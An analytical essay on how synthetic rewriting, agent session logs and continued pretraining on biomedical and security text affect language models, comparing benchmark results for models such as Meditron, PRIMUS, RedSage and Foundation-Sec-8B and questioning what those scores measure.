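A trainer can also use compute to generate new versions of the text. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) turned 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens into 455 million tokens of new text, 350 times as much. In their method, EntiGraph, OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo first lists the people, places, concepts and other entities in a document. It then receives the document again with two or three of those entities and writes an analysis of how they are related.

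A document with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so the program can prompt for thousands of different analyses of one short book. Paraphrasing the book thousands of times would produce much more repetitive text.

To test the method, Yang and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on the synthetic text for two epochs, with general text mixed in. The model's accuracy on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the books, answered without access to the books, rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original books made accuracy slightly worse, even after the team tuned the number of epochs and the amount of general text. Training on simple paraphrases helped, but accuracy rose more slowly with the amount of text than it did with the synthetic text, and the team stopped generating paraphrases at 38 million tokens.

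Accuracy with EntiGraph rose log-linearly up to 455 million tokens of synthetic text, with each tenfold increase in text adding about the same number of percentage points. This trend must eventually end because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

Retrieval still improved scores more than training alone. When a search program supplied passages from the books, the original Llama model scored 60.4% and the model trained on synthetic text scored 62.6%. Training alone gave about 80% of the improvement that retrieval gave, and using both added about 2 percentage points over retrieval alone.

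### Why rewriting adds no facts

A model can learn more from a rewritten book than from the original. Suppose one chapter links A to B and another links B to C. A model trained on the book may learn both links without connecting A to C. A rewriting program that takes the whole book as input can state that connection explicitly.

Yang and colleagues built a simple mathematical model of this process. It treats a body of text as a network in which each entity has direct links to λ others on average. The rewriter repeatedly picks two entities and, if a chain of links leads from one to the other, writes the connection down. After enough rewriting, the trained model knows every connection that follows from the original links. In a very large network, the share of all pairs it can ever know is about

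C = (1 − ρ)², where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = exp(λ(ρ − 1)).

If λ = 2, then ρ is 0.20 and C is 0.64. The remaining 36% of pairs stay unknown however much text the rewriter produces, because no chain of links joins the two items in each pair.

The same model explains the shape of the gain. If t is the number of synthetic documents, the share of known pairs is roughly

p + C × (1 − Σₖ μₖ(1 − aₖ)ᵗ),

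where p is the share linked in the source, μₖ is the share of pairs in group k and aₖ is the chance that one document reveals a given pair in that group. Some pairs turn up in many analyses and the trained model learns them early, while others turn up rarely. The sum therefore rises fast, then roughly in line with the logarithm of t, and finally levels off. The formula fitted the measured accuracies closely, and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) presents the same log-linear trend and fit.

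Information theory gives a more general limit. Let F be the facts about a subject, D the source documents, M the rewriting model and S the synthetic text. Then

I(F; S) ≤ I(F; D, M),

where I is the amount that one thing reveals about another. The synthetic text can reveal no more about the subject than the documents and the rewriting model already do together. If nobody has published the result of an experiment and the rewriting model can't work it out, rewriting will not supply it.

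But M can matter a great deal, because GPT-4 was trained on far more than 265 books and some of its knowledge may pass into the synthetic text. That probably explains only part of the gain here, since GPT-4 scored 51.3% on the questions without the books, less than the small model did after training. A rewriter can also add mistakes. EntiGraph reduces this risk by giving the rewriter the full document every time, which keeps the output close to the source but requires the rewriter to process each document thousands of times.

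### Variety of wording

The value of rewriting depends on how much the versions differ. Lin, Berges and colleagues (*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, 2025) had a model propose ways to study each document, such as drawing a timeline, making up questions or comparing an idea with a familiar one. The model then applied each one separately to produce a new text. They compared this approach with simpler ones by training Llama 3.1 8B on about 4 billion words from each, mixed with 10% general text.

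| Training text | Correct answers, obscure facts from Wikipedia | Correct answers, facts from company filings |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7% | 4% |
| Original documents, repeated | 16% | 18% |
| Paraphrases | 26% | 44% |
| Questions and answers | 48% | 44% |
| Active Reading | 63% | 66% |
| No further training, but the right document supplied with each question | 66% | 85% |

Lin and colleagues found that all the methods covered the facts about equally well: after about 75 generated passages per document, each method's synthetic text contained the answers to most of 100 sampled questions. The main difference was that Active Reading produced less repetitive text. More paraphrases stopped helping early, and the gains from more questions and answers levelled off later, while more Active Reading text was still improving results at 4 billion words.

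Every major language model trains on Wikipedia, usually several times, yet the original Llama model could answer only 7% of these Wikipedia questions. A model that has seen most of PubMed Central may likewise have retained few of the rarer facts. In that case, the useful supply of text includes papers the model has already seen, provided the trainer can pay to rewrite them.

Larger collections are harder to learn. The articles in this test make up only about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When Lin and colleagues added rewritten versions of 4 and then 16 times as many articles, recall of the original facts fell substantially. They restored recall by making the training steps 30 times larger and mixing in much more general text. The general text may do more than prevent forgetting, because it improved recall of the new facts even though the model trained on them the same amount.

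They then rewrote all 6 million articles into 1 trillion tokens, about 167,000 for each article. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on this text for four epochs, together with an equal amount of general text. The model scored 23.5% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. The original Llama model scored 7.3%, a Llama model with 405 billion parameters scored 17.1%, and DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion, scored 24.9%. With enough rewriting, a small model can thus learn about as many rare facts as a very large one.

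That run processed 8 trillion tokens and took 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual rule, nine times as much as one pass of a 70-billion-parameter model over 100 billion biomedical tokens. It would cost about $1.2 million at $4.50 per GPU-hour, not counting the cost of generating the text. Wikipedia has only a few billion tokens, so doing the same for the whole biomedical literature would cost many times more.

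Training on rewritten text helps less with questions that require reasoning. On company-filing questions of all types, Active Reading raised the score from 6% to 27%, but supplying the right document raised it to 44%.

### What a rewritten token is worth

Synthetic tokens are worth much less for training than new ones. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rewrite 164,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia. They trained 300-million-parameter models on the rewrites and the 200 million original tokens, and measured loss on other web pages.

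With 32 versions of every document, loss fell from 3.55 to 3.41. By their estimate, the standard method would have needed 1.48 times as much original text to do as well. More versions would probably have added little, as the gain had almost stopped growing. The rewritten documents average 708 tokens, so the whole set holds

164,000 × 32 × 708 = 3.7 billion tokens.

Those rewritten tokens were equivalent to about 96 million tokens of new text (0.48 × 200 million), so on average one new token matched nearly 40 rewritten ones.

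Arranging the synthetic text differently made each synthetic token more useful. Joining all the versions of a document into one long "megadoc" raised the benefit from 1.48 to 1.64 times the original text. Splitting the original into pieces and having the model explain how each leads to the next raised it to 1.80. The explanations are shorter than the rewritten documents, so about 14 synthetic tokens then gave the same benefit as one new token. Megadocs also let the small models train for longer before overfitting.

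The rewriting model was far larger than the models trained on its output and had been trained on vastly more text, so the smaller models may have been learning information it had picked up in its own training. Kim and colleagues think this is not the whole explanation, because when the trained models were five times as large, they gained more from the same synthetic text. If the gains came mainly from catching up with the rewriting model, stronger models would be expected to gain less. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier work in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct learned more facts from its own rewrites of a small collection.

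### Rewriting without a stronger model

A trainer who already has the best available model can't use a better one to rewrite the text. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, tested this case with 5 billion tokens of educational web pages. For each model size, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, they trained a rewriter of the same size with one pass over those pages. They taught it the task with 1,000 example documents from a stronger model, too few to pass on much knowledge. The rewriter turned the pages into tutorials, tables, mathematical explanations and lists of questions and answers.

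They also charged the cost of rewriting to the training budget. For a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens, a share R of them written by a rewriter with N_r parameters, the total is

FLOP ≈ 6ND + 4N_rRD.

Rewriting adds the compute needed to read the original text and write the new version. If the rewriting model is the same size as the model being trained, a rewritten token takes two thirds more compute than an original one.

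Even counting the computing used for rewriting, rewriting beat repetition at every model size. Repeating the original pages made the models worse after about three epochs. Models trained on mixtures of original and rewritten text kept improving, and the best share of rewritten text rose with the computing budget. For the largest model, that share was 13% with enough computing for three passes over the original pages and 71% with enough for 24.

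With the larger budget, rewriting uses part of the computing. The rest is enough to train on about 81 billion tokens, of which 58 billion are rewritten and 24 billion are original, so the model trains on each original page nearly five times. Its loss was still falling slightly at this point, from about 1.169 bits per byte with a budget of 21 passes to 1.165 with 24.

For a 70-billion-parameter model and 3 billion tokens of security text, a budget of 24 passes is about $94,000, whereas overfitting might otherwise make text the limit at $12,000. The same pattern may not hold, because Roberts and colleagues trained small models from scratch on general web pages. Rewriting also helped less when they started from a better collection of pages, which suggests that it may help less with carefully edited journal articles.

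Rewriting improved results on mathematics and computer code at every budget. But on general knowledge and reasoning questions, which are closer to medical exams, repeating the original text was better until the budget exceeded six passes.

In a separate test with plenty of original text, a 22-billion-parameter model trained with 32% of its text rewritten by an existing small model had a lower average loss (0.983 bits per byte) than an otherwise identical model trained only on original text (1.061). It also predicted 10 of 16 kinds of text better than the small model did. An earlier projection was that paraphrasing would stop helping at about 7 billion parameters.

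But a third of that improvement was on computer code, where loss fell from 1.106 to 0.694. The rewriter had trained on a lot of code and the original web pages contained little, so the rewriter's own knowledge of code probably produced much of this gain. On scientific papers, loss fell only from 0.766 to 0.760.

### Records of people working with AI agents

Security specialists now do much of their work through AI agents, programs in which a language model runs software tools and reads the results. The logs of these sessions are training text that does not come from documents. Unlike a rewritten article, a log can contain new information, because it records how real systems responded.

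The largest such collection described so far comes from the Spanish company Alias Robotics. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reports 230,935 session logs with 26 million user prompts, gathered through the company's agent software over fourteen months to May 2026. Only part of the text is machine-generated, since people gave the instructions and corrected mistakes. The company shares the collection only with partner organisations and selected customers, so it does not add to the supply of public text. Publishing it would be difficult because users often pasted passwords and other confidential details into their prompts.

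Mayoral-Vilches argues that AI in security is held back by a shortage of records of experts at work, rather than by the ability of base models. If he is right, counts of public security prose leave out the scarcest kind of data. But the company has an interest in that conclusion, and the volume of the logs is a poor measure of their value, since more than a quarter of the prompts concern business tasks or connecting software. Earlier research he cites also found that models trained on such logs can come to depend on the exact format of the tools and do much worse after small changes to it.

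Agents produce more logs as people use them, so a company with many users could collect useful training data long after it had run out of published documents. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has no such source unless others publish their logs.

### Withholding text

Leaving text out of pretraining shows how much it contributes to a model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes language models trained without dual-use biology text, which could help with both harmful and legitimate work. It concludes that leaving this text out gives open-weight models a safeguard that resists tampering. This implies that the models did not fully learn the missing material from other scientific text and could not easily learn it in later training.

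This agrees with the finding in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* that specialist text helps more during pretraining than afterwards. The result for the genome model Evo 2 is less reassuring, because further training on the withheld viral sequences did improve its predictions. The two results need not conflict, since genome models learn from genetic sequences rather than written explanations and are usually much smaller than leading language models.

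Most developers of open-weight models have probably not removed biology text this thoroughly. Experiments that withhold text are therefore more likely to overstate than understate how much the same text would add to an ordinary released model.

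## What models trained on this text gained

Most open models trained further on biomedical or security text score one to four points higher, on average, than the models they started from. At least one scored lower. In security, much of the gain comes from one or two tests about known vulnerabilities. A biology model trained on text made from databases improved far more, but on a test its developers had designed to match the training text.

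These figures compare each model with its own base. A specialist model may outperform an unrelated model of the same size only because it started from a better base.

### Medicine

The early open medical models gained little from continued pretraining. Meditron-70B, trained in 2023 on 48 billion mostly medical tokens, averaged 1.8 points more on medical tests than its base, Llama 2. BioMistral-7B, trained on 3 billion tokens from PMC, averaged 0.9 points less than its base before its developers combined the two models' weights. PMC-LLaMA's developers also tuned it on medical instructions, so comparing the finished model with its base does not show how much it gained from the papers alone.

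*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared medical models with the base models they were adapted from and found few consistent gains. The title of a related paper, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), states the same finding.

These models are all old, and newer base models were trained on far more text. Llama 2, the base for Meditron, was pretrained on about 2 trillion tokens, an eighteenth as many as Qwen3. Meditron's small gain is therefore more surprising, because a less thoroughly trained base should have had more left to learn. In the 2025 Biomed-Enriched experiment, training a newer base on 33.6 billion tokens of PMC articles gave a similar gain of 1.3 points.

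### A base model with little biology

The largest gain comes from a base model that had seen unusually little biology. Seo and colleagues used Gravity-16B-A3B. They report that its pretraining included no biological corpus, though its web text presumably mentioned biology. They started from a checkpoint saved before annealing, the last stage of pretraining, in which the weight updates gradually shrink.

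Training on TheBioCollection, scientific papers and web text raised the model's score from 0.223 to 0.499 on 1,650 questions in 18 tasks. A control run used the same papers and web text without the database records and reached 0.385, so 59% of the improvement came from the papers, the web text and the annealing. The database records added the other 0.114, a 30% rise over the control.

| Task | Before training | Papers and web text | Database text added |
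|---|---|---|---|
| Locating features in DNA | 0.134 | 0.208 | 0.516 |
| Designing proteins that bind to a small molecule or to another protein | 0.234 | 0.297 | 0.645 |
| Predicting how a genetic change affects gene activity | 0.015 | 0.624 | 0.498 |
| Linking facts from different areas of biology | 0.313 | 0.493 | 0.507 |
| All tasks | 0.223 | 0.385 | 0.499 |

The database text helped most where the training records had the same form as the test questions. Seo and colleagues kept the molecules, proteins and sequences in these tests out of the training data, so the model could not recall the answers. But unlike the control model, it had been trained on the format.

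The 150 four-option questions that link facts from different areas are closer to ordinary scientific knowledge. Training on papers and web text raised the number of correct answers from 47 to 74, and the database text raised it to 76.

Part of the doubling probably came from learning to answer in the required form. The base model scored 0.015 on gene activity, which is so low that it probably failed to do this. The control model scored 0.624 without seeing any of the database records, and adding them lowered the score.

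This experiment is still good evidence that scientific text can help a model previously trained on little of it. It doesn't show how much of the control's gain came from the 54 billion tokens of papers, because the control was also trained on web text during that run.

### What the 15.88% for PRIMUS measures

In security, Yu and colleagues report that continued pretraining on PRIMUS improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 15.88%. The figure is the percentage rise in a sum of seven test scores:

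sum = five accuracies + one F1 score − average error in predicting severity.

In the severity test, the model rates vulnerabilities on a scale from 0 to 10. Its average error fell from 1.27 to 1.09, which accounts for half of the rise in the sum. Another quarter comes from root-cause mapping, in which the model reads a description of a vulnerability and names its category in CWE, MITRE's list of programming weaknesses.

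A percentage rise in such a sum depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. The sum went from 2.294 to 2.658. If Yu and colleagues had scored severity as 10 minus the error, the same results would have given

12.294 → 12.658, a rise of 3.0%.

The five accuracies are easier to interpret. They rose by 2.8 points on average, or by 1.4 points without root-cause mapping.

Most of the improvement came from web text. The 2.57 billion tokens filtered from FineWeb raised the sum by 11.5% on their own, while the 191 million hand-picked tokens raised it by 2.1% and made the severity predictions slightly worse. More than half of the hand-picked tokens are vulnerability entries, so training on many short descriptions of vulnerabilities evidently did not help the model rate their severity.

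Suryanto and colleagues later tested the same pair of models as Yu and colleagues and got very different results on some of the same tests. On SecEval, a set of more than 2,000 multiple-choice questions, Yu's team had found a gain of 0.4 points, while Suryanto's team found a gain of 25.8. On a set of questions about threat intelligence, Yu's team found a gain of 2.6 points and Suryanto's team found a loss of 5.9. Yu's team put five solved examples before each question, and Suryanto's team gave none. A model that knows the answer can still lose the point by replying in the wrong format, and continued pretraining may change how a model replies as well as what it knows.

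### Two tests behind most of RedSage's gain

For RedSage, Suryanto and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3-8B-Base on web text, on curated text and on both. They tested each copy on nine sets of security questions, with five solved examples before each question. GPT-5, included for comparison, received no examples. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Qwen3-8B-Base | Web text | Curated text | Both | GPT-5 |
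|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence (CTI-Bench) | 68.8 | 68.4 | 70.8 | 71.0 | 76.5 |
| Root-cause mapping (CTI-Bench) | 63.5 | 67.6 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 74.2 |
| CyberMetric | 92.0 | 93.8 | 92.2 | 92.6 | 95.6 |
| Computer security (MMLU) | 83.0 | 86.0 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 86.0 |
| SecBench | 82.8 | 83.6 | 81.6 | 81.8 | 87.5 |
| SecEval | 75.6 | 76.1 | 76.0 | 75.8 | 83.0 |
| Weaknesses (SECURE) | 92.7 | 93.3 | 93.1 | 93.2 | 92.7 |
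| Vulnerabilities (SECURE) | 75.1 | 81.3 | 85.5 | 87.2 | 88.7 |
| Attack methods (SECURE) | 93.8 | 93.7 | 94.3 | 94.0 | 92.4 |
| Average | 80.81 | 82.66 | 84.45 | 84.56 | 86.29 |

The curated text appears to have improved scores about twice as much as 11.7 billion tokens of web text did, but 78% of its gain came from root-cause mapping and the SECURE questions on vulnerabilities. On the other seven tests, it added an average of 1.0 point, compared with 0.9 for the web text. Training on the web text first and then the curated text raised the average score only 0.11 points above training on the curated text alone.

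The gain on the SECURE vulnerability questions may have little to do with security knowledge. Alibaba's chat version of Qwen3-8B, which had no RedSage training, scored 87.4% on them without any examples. That is 12 points above the base model's score with five examples, and about the same as the best RedSage base model's. The base model probably had much of the knowledge it needed but handled the prompt badly.

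RedSage's largest published gain, 5.6 points over Qwen3-8B, also comes from comparing chat models. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B chat model averaged 75.7% across the nine tests, five points below its base model, partly because it received no examples. RedSage's chat model scored only about three points below its base. So part of the 5.6-point gain reflects how well each chat model kept its base model's abilities.

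For the model trained on both kinds of text, the extra training lowered the average score on six general tests from 70.9% to 69.2%.

### Whether the training records contain the answers

A record in NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) normally gives the vulnerability's CWE category, which is what models have to identify in root-cause mapping. The additional collection for RedSage has 194,134 NVD records, about two thirds of those that existed at the time. If these were a random selection, they would include about 660 of the 1,000 vulnerabilities in the test.

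Suryanto and colleagues don't state whether the records kept their CWE categories. It is also unclear whether "Seed only", their description of one model's training data, includes the additional collection. They filtered the instruction-tuning data to remove conversations that closely resembled their own benchmark questions, but describe no similar check of the pretraining text against the established tests.

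Several results suggest that labelled records caused much of the gain. The NVD records in RedSage, at 310 tokens each, are long enough to include more than a description. PRIMUS-Seed has far more vulnerability entries, but they average 175 tokens, and training on that collection raised the root-cause mapping score by only 1.9 points. Suryanto and colleagues also trained the larger Qwen3-32B on half of their security conversations and the main curated set without the NVD records, and its score on the same task rose by only 0.5 points. The number of parameters trained in that run was about 1% of the model's total, so the result is weaker evidence than training all the parameters would give.

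MITRE's CWE pages are another possible source. They are in the main curated set and often list example vulnerabilities for each weakness, but they cover far fewer cases than the NVD.

Even if the answers were in the training text, the model probably did not memorize many of them. Each adjustment of the weights used 1,024 sequences of text. At about one document per sequence, one pass over all 488,110 curated documents takes

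488,110 / 1,024 ≈ 480 adjustments,

and fewer if several documents share a sequence. That is very little training for memorizing 194,134 separate records. It could be enough to learn which category NIST usually assigns to a certain kind of description, especially for the most common weaknesses.

Learning NIST's habits would also explain how a model with 8 billion parameters could beat GPT-5 by four points on this test while scoring lower on most of the others. This skill is useful to someone who sorts vulnerability reports, but it is narrow and gives little evidence about whether the model understands how an attack works.

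Scoring the model on CVE records published after its training data was collected would test whether it had memorized records. If the score stayed near 78%, the model must have learned a general rule. A large drop would suggest that it was recalling records, but could also reflect new kinds of vulnerability.

### A better base was worth more than specialist training

Foundation-Sec-8B shows a similar pattern, averaging 76.9% in tests by Suryanto and colleagues, compared with 75.4% for its base, Llama 3.1-8B. Nearly three quarters of that gap came from root-cause mapping.

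Kassianik and colleagues ran each of their own tests ten times and averaged the results. Scores rose from 63.0% to 72.0% on root-cause mapping and from 62.3% to 66.2% on threat intelligence questions. They report these gains as 14.29% and 6.26%, which are percentages of the original scores. The CyberMetric score stayed at 84.8%, and the SecBench score fell from 73.5% to 72.3%.

Qwen3-8B-Base, with no extra security training, averaged 80.8% on the nine tests. It beat Foundation-Sec-8B on every test except root-cause mapping and the SECURE vulnerability questions. Switching from Llama 3.1-8B to Qwen3-8B-Base added 5.4 points, more than three times the gain from Cisco's continued pretraining.

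Anyone who wanted high scores on these tests would therefore have gained more by waiting for the next open-weight release than by collecting 5 billion tokens of security text. RedSage combines the two approaches, but most of its lead over Foundation-Sec-8B comes from its better base model.

### Text the base model had already read

One reason for small gains may be that the base models had already been trained on much of the specialist text. The web text in both PRIMUS and RedSage came from Common Crawl, through FineWeb, and developers of base models commonly use the same archive. Qwen3 came out in 2025, a few months after the last FineWeb snapshot used for RedSage, so its developers could have trained it on nearly all of the same pages.

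PMC papers have been easy to obtain in a form ready for training since 2020, when the research group EleutherAI released the Pile, an open collection that included PMC papers and PubMed abstracts. Meta and Alibaba have not published full lists of the documents they trained on, so outsiders cannot directly measure how much of this text those documents include.

An informal, undated experiment tested the effect of repeating PMC papers in training. Pythia-1B, a small model that EleutherAI had trained on the Pile, was trained for two more passes over 22 billion tokens of the Pile's PMC papers.

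| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity per word, PMC papers | 23.65 | 19.56 |
| Perplexity per word, PubMed abstracts | 22.49 | 22.12 |
| Correct answers on HeadQA | 28.9% | 28.4% |

The model became much better at predicting full papers, as shown by its lower perplexity, but no better at HeadQA, a set of questions from Spanish examinations for health workers. Its HeadQA score changed by half a point, less than the standard error of 0.9.

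The abstracts help to explain this. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the improvements per word were

full papers: ln(23.65 / 19.56) = 0.190

abstracts: ln(22.49 / 22.12) = 0.017.

The model's improvement at predicting full papers was about eleven times as large as its improvement on abstracts. If it had learned much more biology, it should have become clearly better at abstracts too, so much of what it learned was probably specific to the full papers, such as their layout, citation style and wording. It may also have memorized parts of the test papers, if they were among those it reread.

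But HeadQA was a poor test for this model. Guessing would score 20% to 25%, so 29% is only a little better than chance, and the model may be too small to make use of the text it was trained on. The experiment shows that a lower loss on papers doesn't always mean better answers, but it doesn't show whether a larger model would have learned more from the same text.

### Explaining the small gains

Earlier training on the same text is only one possible explanation for small gains. The trainers may also have used too little text, trained too lightly or chosen poor settings, and some of the tests may leave little room to improve.

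RedSage's own benchmark helps separate these explanations. Language models generated its 30,000 multiple-choice questions from the same curated documents that RedSage trained on. Qwen3-8B-Base answered 84.2% correctly before training on those documents and 85.2% afterwards. It therefore needed no further training to recall or infer most of the answers, but training on the source documents reduced its errors by only 6%.

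Prior learning explains why the base model started with a high score, but not why it learned so few of the remaining answers from further training. Some questions may be faulty, since GPT-5 scored only 88.7%. But the base model scored more than four points below GPT-5, and training on the documents that contained the answers closed less than a quarter of that gap.

Light training is a good explanation for this. RedSage was trained on its text only once, with a learning rate, which scales each adjustment to the model, of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. Seo and colleagues used a rate 160 times as high, though for a different model at an earlier stage of training. In the Active Reading experiments, a model learned few rare facts from repeated training on the original documents, and a single pass would presumably teach even fewer.

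A higher learning rate would probably hurt general performance, because it makes forgetting more likely, and RedSage's scores on general tests fell even at the low rate. More general text in the mixture might limit the loss. Other settings can also matter a good deal, as the mathematical experiments with Llama 3.2 3B showed.

There is much less support for the idea that the trainers simply had too little text.

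| Training | Specialist text, including any replay (billions of tokens) | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| RedSage, curated text | 0.15–0.85 | +3.6 |
| PRIMUS | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| BioMistral-7B | 3 | −0.9 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 5.1 | +1.5 |
| RedSage, web text | 11.7 | +1.8 |
| OLMo2-7B on PMC articles | 33.6 | +1.3 |
| Meditron-70B | 48 | +1.8 |

The table shows no sign that more text brought larger gains, though its rows are only roughly comparable because the tests and base models differ. The comparison within RedSage is cleaner because the base model and tests were the same, and the smaller collection produced twice the gain. At this scale, a collection's content and how closely it matches the test seem to matter more than its size.

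Some of the tests leave little room for improvement. Qwen3-8B-Base equalled GPT-5 on SECURE's questions about weaknesses and beat it on those about attack methods. It also scored 92% on CyberMetric, and training on curated text raised that score by 0.2 points, or one of the test's 500 questions.

But this cannot explain the results on SecBench or SecEval. GPT-5 scored about five points higher than the base model on SecBench and about seven points higher on SecEval, while training on both kinds of text left RedSage slightly worse on SecBench and almost unchanged on SecEval. In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, Llama 3.1-70B scored 91.8% on CyberMetric and 83.2% on SecBench, far above both the 8-billion-parameter Llama and Foundation-Sec-8B. The better scores in those tests came from a larger model of the same family rather than from more security text.

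The most likely explanation is that the base models had already learned the common facts that tests tend to cover, and that one pass over new documents was not enough to teach many of the rarer ones. Researchers could test this directly by using facts published after the base model's training ended and varying the number of passes, the learning rate and the amount of rewriting. If none of these changes raised the score much, poor training would no longer be a plausible explanation.

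### What multiple-choice tests miss

In a typical multiple-choice test, the evaluator compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, so the model does not have to write a sentence or complete a task. Medical exam questions usually describe the important symptoms and list the possible diagnoses, whereas a doctor has to find out which symptoms matter and think of the diagnoses. Laboratory work also depends on noticing when a step has gone wrong, and often on manual skill, which no written test can measure.

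Security work is similar. An analyst chooses what to examine, runs a program, interprets its output and changes course when something fails. Kassianik and colleagues used only two of CTIBench's five parts because most of the others require a model that follows instructions consistently, and base models do not. Suryanto and colleagues left interactive hacking contests out of their benchmark comparison for a similar reason.

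These tests may understate what specialist text adds. Kassianik and colleagues report that when they tuned both Foundation-Sec-8B and Llama 3.1-8B to identify attack methods in written reports, Foundation-Sec-8B did over 10% better in an internal evaluation. Cisco has not published the details, but the result suggests that continued pretraining can make later training on a practical task more effective, even when exam scores barely change.

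Llama-Primus-Merged, made by blending a PRIMUS model's weights with Llama's, beat Llama on practice questions for CISSP, a professional security certificate. It led by 1.2 points when both models had to answer immediately and by 3.2 points when both could reason in writing first. The extra knowledge may be more useful when a model can reason before answering, although the PRIMUS model had also received some instruction tuning.

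Scores for written answers can be misleading too. In RedSage's own test of 240 open-ended questions, the final model scored 7 percentage points higher than Qwen3-8B for correctness. But Meta's Llama-3.3-70B wrote the conversations used to tune RedSage, helped check the test questions and graded the answers, so its grades may have favored answers that resembled its own writing. In one published example, it marked a command wrong for using the short form of an option when the reference answer used the long form. Running the command would have been a better check.

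Interactive tests avoid some of these problems. In NYU-CTF and CyBench, for example, a model uses software tools to solve security puzzles, and a program can check the solution. If researchers gave the base and specialist versions the same tools, instruction tuning and time limit, the difference in completed tasks would measure much more directly what the specialist text added to practical skill.
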